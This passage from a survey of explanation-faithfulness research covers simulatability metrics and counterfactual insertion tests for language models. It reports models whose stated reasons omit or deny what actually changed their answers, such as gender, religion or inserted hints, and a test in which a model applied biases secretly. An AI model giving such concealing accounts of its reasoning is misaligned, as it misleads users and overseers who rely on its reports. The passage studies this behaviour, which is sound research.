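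The high agreement with wrong answers in the first row is partly a result of the design. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so many participants probably already believed the wrong answer. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues warn that measuring reliance by agreement has this problem, and describe an alternative in which people answer both before and after seeing the model's prediction. The differences between rows are more informative, although the rise from 78.2% to 82.8% is small enough that it could be due to chance.

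Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points, although participants clicked on them only about 28% of the time. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. One self-contradictory explanation from Theta included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America.

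Reasoning models add another type of explanation, the long trace they write before answering. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones and earned a small bonus for every correct judgment. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants.

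| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted more of the right answers and about the same share of the wrong ones. This doesn't support their conclusion that traces, like one-sided arguments, make people accept answers whether or not they are right. One-sided arguments did raise acceptance of wrong answers, and arguments on both sides lowered it, but each condition included only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of four or seven points could easily be due to chance.

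The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the reasoning traces, which R1 had written while working out its answers, and for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards.

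## Whether an explanation lets an observer predict the model

Simulatability is how well an observer, either a person or another model, can predict a model's output when given its explanation. To test it, researchers have an observer predict the model's answers with and without the explanation, then compare the predictions with the model's actual answers. This is more demanding than asking people whether an explanation convinces them, which can't show whether it is true of the model. The test needs neither gold answers nor anyone's opinion of the explanation. Its main difficulty is that an explanation can make an answer easy to predict simply by containing it.

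### Explanations that give the answer away

Rajani and colleagues found that the human-written reasons in CoS-E were a better guide to the answer than the questions were. They trained BERT on three-choice questions, giving it the answer choices and the reason but not the question. It picked the gold answer for 84.5% of the development questions, compared with 63.8% when it had the question but not the reason, and 89.8% when it had both.

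This is not surprising, because the workers knew the gold answer and often named it. When Rajani and colleagues kept only the reasons that shared no word with any answer choice, BERT scored 67.6%, just four points more than with the question alone. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasons that name a choice, although BERT also had far fewer reasons to learn from.

People did much worse than BERT when neither saw the question. Crowdworkers who saw only the explanation and the choices picked the gold answer 52% of the time with CoS-E reasons, and the model's answer 42% of the time with the reasons that GPT wrote in CAGE. Random guessing would give about 33% if these were three-choice questions, as in most of the paper's experiments. BERT had trained on thousands of reasons paired with their answers and could learn the habits of CoS-E's writers, while the crowdworkers had no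 such training, so the same reason can reveal the answer to one observer but not to another.

When an explanation names the model's answer, an observer can predict the answer from it, but this shows nothing about the model's reasoning. For example, a model might pick "have fun" because that option contains a verb, then explain, "People want to have fun." An observer who reads this will predict the answer correctly, and would do just as well if the model had picked at random and then repeated its answer in a sentence. Any process that writes its explanation after the answer can make the two match.

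### Adjusting for leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that limits the influence of such explanations. Let *x* be the question with its choices, *ŷ* the model's answer and *ê* its explanation. The observer predicts *ŷ* three times: from the question and the explanation, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. Write 𝟙[*ŷ* | …] for 1 if the prediction from the listed information is right and 0 if it is wrong. The gain on one item is

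𝟙[*ŷ* | *x*, *ê*] − 𝟙[*ŷ* | *x*]

The third prediction sorts the items into two groups. An item counts as leaking if the observer gets the answer right from the explanation alone. The score averages the gain within each group and then averages the two results:

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

where LAS₀ is the average gain on the items that don't leak and LAS₁ the average gain on those that do. An invented case shows the effect.

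| Invented items | Number | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60% | 100% | 40 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 50% | 45% | −5 |
| All together | 100 | 58% | 89% | 31 |

The raw gain is 31 points, but the adjusted gain is (40 − 5) / 2 = 17.5 points. The adjustment gives the 20 explanations that don't leak the same weight as the 80 that do, so the 5-point loss among the 20 has more effect on the score. But it also means a small group can change the score a lot. One more correct prediction among the 20 would raise the adjusted gain by 2.5 points, compared with about 0.6 for one among the 80.

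Hase and colleagues applied the score to CoS-E v1.0, using T5 both for the models that explained their answers and for the observer. They compared two systems that used separate models for explaining and answering with two that trained a single model to do both. The table gives results for the development questions, with 95% margins for the adjusted gain.

| Source of the explanations | Observer right with explanation (%) | Adjusted gain in points |
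|---|---|---|
| People, explaining the gold answer | 90.1 | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| Separate models, one reason written for each choice | 88.5 | 10.3 ± 3.4 |
| Separate models, reason written before the answer (as in CAGE) | 82.2 | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
| Single model, reason written for its answer | 92.3 | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| Single model, reason written without its answer | 81.1 | −7.1 ± 3.6 |

The single model that wrote reasons for its own answers made the observer most accurate, but its adjusted gain was indistinguishable from zero. Its explanations leaked the answer for about 86% of the items. The CAGE design did slightly better after adjustment, though its explanations tended to leak where the observer could already guess the answer from the question. The best system wrote a reason for every choice, and a second model scored each choice together with its reason. Hase and colleagues describe its score as roughly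 human-level. However, the human score measures how well the reasons help an observer predict the gold answer, so it doesn't show whether those reasons describe any model.

These scores vary with the observer and with chance. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with different random starting points, the best system's adjusted gain was 7.2 in one run and 13.4 in another. Three of them also acted as observers for 600 items from CoS-E and e-SNLI. Explanations had helped the T5 observer on 159 of these items. Of those 159, they helped the human observer on only 50 and made no difference on 104. Often the person could already predict the answer from the question.

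Crowdworkers' ratings did not follow the adjusted gain. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer. On CoS-E, explanations that revealed the answer averaged 2.58 on a five-point scale, and the others averaged 2.44. The difference is small, but training a model to please such raters could encourage it to restate its answers.

The adjustment also doesn't remove leakage. In the leaking group, the observer sees the answer only when the explanation is present, so the whole 40-point gain in the invented case could come from reading the answer in the explanation. Averaging only limits that group to half of the score. An adjusted gain of 17.5 points could come from explanations that revealed nothing but the answer in 80 cases and slightly confused the observer in the other 20.

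### What a rationale adds to a restated answer

*REV* confirms this weakness on ECQA. It turns each question and its gold answer into a plain statement, then scores that statement as if it were an explanation. For example, a question about where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh becomes "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Leakage-adjusted simulatability gave these empty restatements quite high scores.

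The REV metric uses the restatement as its starting point instead. Let *b* be the restatement, *r* the rationale and *y* the answer. One evaluator, *g*′, predicts the answer from the restatement alone, and another, *g*, predicts it from the restatement and the rationale together. The score is

REV = log *g*[*r*, *b*](*y*) − log *g*′[*b*](*y*)

If the first evaluator gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.8, the score is log(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47 with natural logarithms. A rationale that adds nothing to the restatement scores about zero, and one that points to another answer scores below zero. On ECQA, the human explanations scored highest and the restatements scored low, as intended. The measure relies on imperfect evaluators. The restatement already contains the answer, so if an evaluator always recognized it there, the rationale could add nothing. RORA, a 2024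 metric, pursues the same aim by making the evaluator insensitive to giveaway words that a small model could exploit.

These metrics separate informative rationales from empty ones, but they don't test faithfulness. REV's formula uses the question, the answer and the rationale, but not the model that gave the answer.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's answers to other questions, so the observer can't succeed just by copying the original answer. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, an observer should expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If the model answers "no", it is correct about penguins, but its explanation has misled the observer about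 how it answers such questions.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a dataset of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. For each explanation, language models wrote ten related questions. Human annotators decided what answer, if any, the original answer and explanation implied for each new question. They followed the explanation where it was relevant and used their own general knowledge to fill gaps. For instance, an explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks implies that pigs can, because people know that pigs are omnivores. Finally, the researchers asked the model the new questions.

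Let *C*\* be the set of new questions for which the explanation implies an answer, *h*(*x*′) the answer an annotator expects for question *x*′, and *o*(*x*′) the model's actual answer. Then

precision = (1 / |*C*\*|) Σ 𝟙[*h*(*x*′) = *o*(*x*′)]

which is the share of expectations that turn out to be right. A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions in *C*\* differ more from each other. An explanation about what people eat, for example, applies to more varied questions than one about what Muslims eat. Generality and precision were almost unrelated, so a broad explanation was no more or less reliable than a narrow one.

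In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where pork is uncommon. This implies that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked whether it is, GPT-4 answered "no". The explanation was sensible and factually sound, but it would lead an observer to mispredict GPT-4's answer about pork belly.

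Precision on StrategyQA was about 77% for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4 it was 81.1% when the explanation came before the answer and 83.9% when it came after. Chen and colleagues had expected explanations written first to be more precise, since the answer could depend on them, but found no clear difference. They also found almost no correlation between precision and plausibility (about 0.02). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.38, so noisy ratings can't account for the result.

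The test can detect explanations that don't reflect the model's views. Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it justify the other answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the forced explanations often implied the opposite of the model's later answers.

However, a precision of 80% is hard to judge by itself. The models answered about 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly, so an observer who ignored the explanation and predicted that the model would answer every new question correctly might have done nearly as well. Measuring what the explanation contributes requires a comparison with predictions made without it.

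### How much explanations improve prediction

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* supplies this comparison with a measure called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question. It predicts the model's answer to the changed question once without the explanation and once with it. If the two accuracies are A₀ and A₁, then

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

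The denominator is the largest possible improvement. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.30, meaning that predictors made 30% fewer errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction with the explanation, and a negative score means that explanations made predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven tabular datasets. Tabular data consist of records with fixed features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. The researchers turned these records into sentences. Six datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, and bank marketing. The seventh, Moral Machines, covers whether a car should stay on course or swerve when people will die either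 way.

Every question had two possible answers. Except in Moral Machines, the two questions in a pair were real records that differed in at most two features, which the researchers chose to avoid artificial changes that made no sense. Five language models served as predictors, and the main results average over all five. Four of them were also among the 18 models tested.

Explanations improved the average prediction for all 18 models, with NSG between 11% and 37%. The table shows some of the results.

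| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |

Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small model, scored best, so more capable models don't necessarily give more informative explanations. More reasoning before the answer made little difference. Among the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users helped predictors more than the chains of thought, which were over five times as long. The researchers suggest that the relevant part may be harder to find in a long chain of thought.

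Explanations helped partly by reducing one common error, in which predictors wrongly predicted that the model would change its answer. Without explanations, predictors made this error in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, depending on the predictor. With explanations, they made it in 12% to 20%. The two strongest predictors made this error least and gained only about five points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. Today's best models might gain even less.

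NSG also varied by subject. It averaged 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on Moral Machines, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's NSG there was −30.4%. A model with a positive average may therefore still give explanations that don't help an observer predict some kinds of decisions.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation of the answer, regardless of its source. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They compared the top three models in each family.

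| Model family | NSG with own explanation (%) | NSG with another model's explanation (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

Predictions were consistently more accurate with a model's own explanations than with another model's, by more than chance would explain. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently the person had joined, while Claude's also cited low salary, an entry-level position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a changed record, which described someone with more education who had been at the company longer. All five predictors were right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong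 when they had the other model's.

The researchers interpret the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But in the table, another model's explanation provides about 90% of the benefit. That explanation can't report what happened inside the model under test, so most of the gain must come from something else. It may come from considerations that many models share, or from correcting the predictors' habit of expecting a change.

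A model could produce even the remaining difference without observing its own computation. If it strongly associates short employment with leaving, it may mention short employment when asked for a reason and rely on it again in the next case. The explanation would then help an observer predict the model's behavior because both reflect the same association.

### Explanations that left every predictor wrong

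The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, with rates of 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The label is a little too strong, because some of these predictions would have been wrong even without the explanation, as can happen when a model does something unexpected.

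In the clearest example, though, the explanation conflicts with the model's behavior. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, explaining that with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the principle still implied staying on course, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, killing the men again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

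The reversals suggest that the pedestrians' gender influenced both decisions and that the explanation left this out. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but that is less likely when two models reverse in the same way. The case also isn't typical. In the income dataset, all five predictors failed more often when a person's education or occupation had changed, but not when race, sex or age had. The researchers conclude that most of the failures they found come from difficulty explaining how relevant features were used, not from an attempt to hide social bias.

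Randomness does not account for most of the failures either. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly on the changed questions to find its most common answer to each. A predictor that always gave this answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% measured with the model's explanations.

### What better prediction proves about the process

The researchers count an NSG of 1 as perfect faithfulness. If faithfulness instead means that an explanation accurately describes what led to the answer, the strength of the evidence depends on which changed questions the observer had to predict the model's answers to.

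Suppose the verb-picking model explains "have fun" by saying that friends enjoy each other's company. If the question is changed so that a pizza replaces the hamburger, an observer who relies on the explanation will expect "have fun" again, and the model will choose it. The prediction is right even though the explanation is false, because looking for a verb gives the same answer. If the question stays the same but the choices become "fun", "tasty" and "get indigestion", the observer will expect "fun". The model will pick "get indigestion" for its verb, so this change can reveal that the explanation is false, which the first change could not.

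Adding more changes like the first would raise the score without making the explanation any more likely to be true. Changes like the second require someone to suspect a particular shortcut and design a question that exposes it. Real records are realistic, but nobody chose them to separate a stated reason from a rival one. If two features change together, a correct prediction doesn't show which of them mattered.

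An observer can mispredict a model even when its explanation is faithful. The observer may misunderstand the explanation or not know an assumption that the model relied on. For example, a model may accurately explain that it compared a hummingbird with a pea by weight. To predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer also needs the model's estimate of the bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't give.

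Better prediction is still useful evidence because it shows that explanations contain information about how a model will behave. Plausibility ratings and similarity to human reasons cannot show this.

### From patient records to everyday questions

Results on tabular data may not carry over to CommonsenseQA. A patient record has a fixed list of features, and an explanation such as "the chest pain and the patient's age suggest heart disease" refers directly to entries in that list. The predictor can see which entries have changed and has only two answers to choose from, compared with five in the full version of CommonsenseQA. The hamburger question has no fixed list of features, and replacing "friends" with "a coach" changes the wording, the likely purpose of the meal and perhaps which choices make sense.

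In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied questions closer to everyday knowledge, using StrategyQA and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. They had language models write new questions and also changed the originals in controlled ways, for instance by replacing a word with a related one, changing "all" to "some", or adding a relevant fact. When language models acted as observers, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. Explanations written before the answer helped no more than those written after it. Human observers, tested on GPT-4's explanations for 50 questions, also predicted better with explanations.

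These gains are larger than those on tabular data, but the two aren't directly comparable because the observer could decline to guess, which apparently counted against its accuracy. On questions with an added fact, the weaker observer scored only 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Explanations may therefore have raised its score partly by making it more willing to guess. The size of the gain also depended on how Hong and Roth changed the questions. Replacing a word usually produced the largest gains for the weaker observer, while changing words such as "all" and "some" produced some of the largest gains for the stronger one.

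StrategyQA is still a yes-or-no task. Another problem with CommonsenseQA is that observers share the common sense it tests. If a model nearly always gives the sensible answer, an observer can predict it without an explanation, leaving little room for improvement. If the observer's accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, NSG is 0.20, which looks respectable, but on 200 questions it would come from only two more correct predictions.

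*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes how to apply NSG to BBQ, a non-tabular question-answering dataset about social bias. The researchers had to modify an existing method for generating the changed questions because it sometimes produced nonsense. A similar approach could work for CommonsenseQA, but it would be most informative on questions where a model's answer differs from the one most people expect. If a model answered that adults use glue sticks in a classroom rather than an office, and cited teachers in its explanation, an observer might predict that it would choose the classroom for staplers too. Few observers would predict that from common sense alone, so a correct prediction would show that the observer had learned something about the model from the explanation.

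## Whether the explanation mentions what changed the answer

Even when an observer predicts a model's answers correctly, it may be unclear which part of the question the model relied on. Researchers can get around this by inserting a word or a hint into the question and running the model again. If the model always picks its most probable token, chance plays no part, so if the answer changes, the insertion caused the change. Researchers then check whether the new explanation mentions the inserted text.

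In the example from Cheah and colleagues, a model changes its answer about Jordan's motive from helpfulness to taking credit when the question includes the detail that he "secretly stayed late at the office". The model's explanation passes the test if it cites the secrecy, but fails if it still describes a generous colleague, because it then omits what changed the answer.

The test doesn't need a human-provided reason or a gold answer. It also avoids one problem with deleting evidence from CoQA's passages, because inserting text leaves the rest of the passage in place.

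### Inserting words into CoS-E questions

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues introduced the test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They trained a small version of T5 to answer and explain questions from CoS-E and two other datasets, then searched for insertions in two ways. One method put a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. The other used a second T5 model, the editor, trained to fill gaps in a question to suit a given answer. With each method, they tried four insertions at each of four positions, or 16 per question.

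One CoS-E question asks where books can be read, with the choices "shelf", "table" and "backpack". The model answered "table" and explained that books are usually read on a table. The editor changed the question to "Where outside can books be read?" The model then answered "backpack" and explained that "books are usually stored in backpacks", without mentioning being outside.

The table gives the results on CoS-E when both methods are combined. Hase and colleagues compared the same four designs for leakage.

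| Design | Questions where an insertion changed the answer (%) | Of these, insertion not mentioned (%) | Unmentioned change, share of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, reason written before the answer | 67.5 | 87.5 | 59.0 |
| Separate models, one reason written for each choice | 63.6 | 81.8 | 52.0 |
| Single model, reason written without its answer | 59.9 | 85.3 | 51.1 |
| Single model, reason written for its answer | 56.8 | 85.6 | 48.6 |

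The explanations usually left out the inserted word that had changed the answer. One of the researchers read 800 explanations to check whether the models had paraphrased the insertions instead of repeating them, and found no paraphrases. No design was consistently better than the others across the datasets.

The 59% figure is the share of questions for which at least one of up to 32 insertions exposed a failure, and more attempts would probably expose more failures. With the editor alone, the highest figure was 46.4%. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading any of these numbers as an overall rate of unfaithful explanations, and note that some insertions make little sense. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reuses the test but has a GPT model write 20 insertions per question to make them more coherent.

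The training data may also be part of the cause. These models learned to imitate CoS-E, where many of the human-written reasons are too vague to mention anything specific in the question.

### Hints that favor an answer

Users have more reason to care whether a model judged someone by a stereotype, or agreed with an answer because they had suggested it, than whether a stray adverb influenced it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) studies such influences using prompts designed to bias the model.

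One of their tasks adapted questions from BBQ, a dataset about social bias. In one, a rich man and a low-income man sign up to help with a library's bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to say who is generally incompetent. Turpin and colleagues had added weak evidence like these actions to the questions, so that a model influenced by a stereotype could cite the evidence instead. According to *Walk the Talk?*, Turpin and colleagues found that explanations could hide social bias in this way.

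In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether newer systems' explanations mention what changed their answers. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found the same kind of omission with their cue about a Stanford professor. Cheah and colleagues point out that the test by Chen, Benton and colleagues shares a limitation with the original insertion test, because both consider only the cases in which the insertion changed the answer.

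### A perfect score for repeating the question

This limitation makes the test easy to pass. A model could copy the whole question into every explanation and never fail, because it would mention "secretly" whenever the word changed its answer. But it would also mention "secretly" when the word made no difference, so a reader couldn't tell which words mattered.

Siegel and colleagues pointed this out in 2024 and proposed instead measuring the correlation between how much an insertion influences the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Explanations should mention influential insertions more often than those without influence. The simplest version needs only four counts, illustrated below with invented numbers.

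| Invented insertions | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Did not change the answer | 60 | 840 | 900 |

Let *a* and *b* be the two counts in the first row, and *c* and *d* those in the second. The phi coefficient between influence and mention is

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

φ is 1 if the explanations mention exactly the influential insertions, 0 if mention and influence are unrelated, and negative if the explanations tend to mention the wrong ones. The numerator is 30 × 840 − 70 × 60 = 21,000, and the denominator is the square root of 100 × 900 × 90 × 910, or about 85,900. This gives a φ of about 0.24, so the explanations carry a little information about which insertions influenced the answer.

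If the model repeats every question in full, all 1,000 insertions count as mentioned. The formula for φ then gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so researchers treat φ as zero. The same happens if the model never mentions an insertion.

The score depends heavily on which insertions are counted. In the invented table, the explanations mention 30% of the insertions that changed the answer, so the original test would give a score of 30%. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a version that counts failures as a share of all insertions. That version would give 1 − 70/1,000, or 93%, mainly because most insertions did not change the answer and so could not count as failures. The paper warns of this effect and also reports the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations mention.

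The 2024 test, called the Correlational Counterfactual Test, uses the size of the shift in the model's probabilities instead of a yes-or-no change. If *p*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* before the insertion and *p*′(*y*) the probability afterwards, the shift is

½ Σ |*p*(*y*) − *p*′(*y*)|

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It ranges from 0 to 1. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had to decide whether a man is outdoors, given that he is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building. It gave 99.8% probability to "neutral", meaning that the text doesn't settle the matter. When the building became "greyish", it gave 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that the man must be outdoors. The shift is 0.94. The explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

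That case comes from Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025). *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* proposed φ as a simpler replacement because companies often don't reveal their models' probabilities. In their experiments, φ accounted for 92% of the variation in the 2024 score, compared with only 9% for the original insertion test.

Correlation has a weakness of its own, since it depends on how often the insertions change the answer. Let *m*₁ be the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, *m*₀ the share of the others that they mention, and *k* the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others. Then

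φ = √*k* (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / √[(*k* *m*₁ + *m*₀)(*k*(1 − *m*₁) + 1 − *m*₀)]

In the invented table, *m*₁ is 0.30, *m*₀ is about 0.067 and *k* is 1/9. If half the insertions had been influential and the explanations had mentioned the same shares of each kind, φ would have been 0.30 instead of 0.24. When influential insertions are rare, unnecessary mentions also lower φ sharply, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored better when asked for concise explanations than for comprehensive ones. To correct for this, Siegel and colleagues vary the requested length and combine the values of *m*₁ and *m*₀ into a score called F-AUROC, which runs from 0.5 for no information to 1 for perfect separation.

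### Larger models and sensible reasons

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters on ECQA and two other datasets. They used a language model to select the most natural-sounding 5% of candidate insertions, then made 20,000 insertions per dataset. Within each model family, larger models scored higher, and scores rose with accuracy on the questions.

This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are better at observing themselves. Siegel and colleagues point out that a capable model may answer and explain everyday questions as a sensible person would, so its explanations match its answers without any self-observation. They warn that the explanations may no longer match when people would disapprove of the real reason for an answer.

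The ECQA results also show how much human examples can affect what a model mentions. Base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, learned how to explain from ten human-written examples in the prompt. On ECQA, they imitated the long human explanations and mentioned more of the insertions than instruction-trained models did, both those that influenced the answer and those that didn't.

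Matching words is a crude way to detect a mention because it misses synonyms and counts a statement that a word is irrelevant as a mention of that word. Redundancy can also hide a cause, as in deletion tests, because adding a word that gives a second sufficient reason for an answer may not change the answer.

### Changing a concept instead of a word

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues change whole concepts, such as a candidate's gender. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man with a compassionate personality or a 26-year-old woman with excellent problem-solving skills. In 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. In one explanation the model cited the younger woman's problem-solving skills, and in another, after the swap, it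 cited the older woman's experience. None of the explanations mentioned gender.

To measure a concept's effect, they compare the model's answer probabilities before and after a change, using

Σ *p*′(*y*) log [*p*′(*y*) / *p*(*y*)]

and average the result over the alternative values of the concept. The sum is zero if the change makes no difference. For the nurse question, the probability of choosing the first candidate rose from 0.26 to 0.70, which gives about 0.42 with natural logarithms. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these effects and the explanation-implied ones.

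For the main experiments, GPT-4o rewrote 30 social bias questions from Turpin and colleagues' version of BBQ and 30 questions from medical licensing exams. Each model answered every version 50 times. The ranges in the table are 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
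| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model scored highest on both sets, whereas more capable models did better in the study of 75 models. But the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. The questions also differ. When the real cause of an answer may be a stereotype, a sensible explanation is less likely to match it.

In one case, all three models almost always declined to say which man at the bake sale was incompetent, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. The mention of wealth had therefore helped make them decline, probably because developers train models to avoid potentially harmful judgments. GPT-4o's explanations never gave wealth as a reason,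 although wealth had an effect of 0.64. They always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03.

Explanations also left out influential concepts when no stereotype was involved. In a question about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer (0.32). The model's explanations never mentioned it but always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

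### Biases that the researchers did not choose in advance

Researchers think to swap genders only if they suspect that gender matters. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for concepts to test. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes concepts that might influence a decision. For each concept, a language model writes two versions of many applications, one that strengthens the concept and one that weakens or removes it, and the model under test decides on both.

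The researchers report an unmentioned bias if the decisions shift in one direction by more than chance would explain and the model cites the concept as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where its decision changed. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. Repeating a concept from the application does not count as citing it, so the test can still detect a bias when the model copies the input.

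The study tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on decisions about job interviews, loans and university admission. Every model had at least one bias that its explanations didn't mention. In hiring, five of the seven favored women without citing gender, and most of the hiring effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. It also found influences that earlier studies had not covered, such as formal writing in loan applications.

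Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and gave the applicant's debts relative to income as the reason. It approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed.

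The 12.4% is tricky to interpret because decisions changed in both directions. By the usual formula for this statistical test, the published figures imply about 350 changed decisions, roughly 220 in favor of the minority-religion applicants and 130 against them. Some of these changes may have come from wording or chance, in which case there was no reason for the explanation to mention religion. But even if every explanation that mentioned religion was for one of the 90 or so extra changes in the applicants' favor, the explanations for about half of those changes would still omit it.

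The researchers checked the method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to apply certain biases, either secretly or openly. The method found 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But some of these mentions denied that the detail mattered, such as one calling it "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method tends to count such denials as citing the concept, a limitation that Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge. If the detail did affect the decision, denying it is worse than leaving it out, because the denial makes the explanation false as well as incomplete.

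### Training models to mention what influenced them

Cheah and colleagues tried to supply what the earlier methods of training on commonsense reasons lacked, a reward for explaining the choice accurately. Let *I* be 1 if an insertion changed the model's answer and 0 if it didn't, and *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for an explanation is

*r* = 𝟙[*M* = *I*]

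The model therefore earns a point for mentioning an insertion that influenced its answer or for leaving out one that didn't. The training examples were split evenly between the two kinds, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would earn only half the points.

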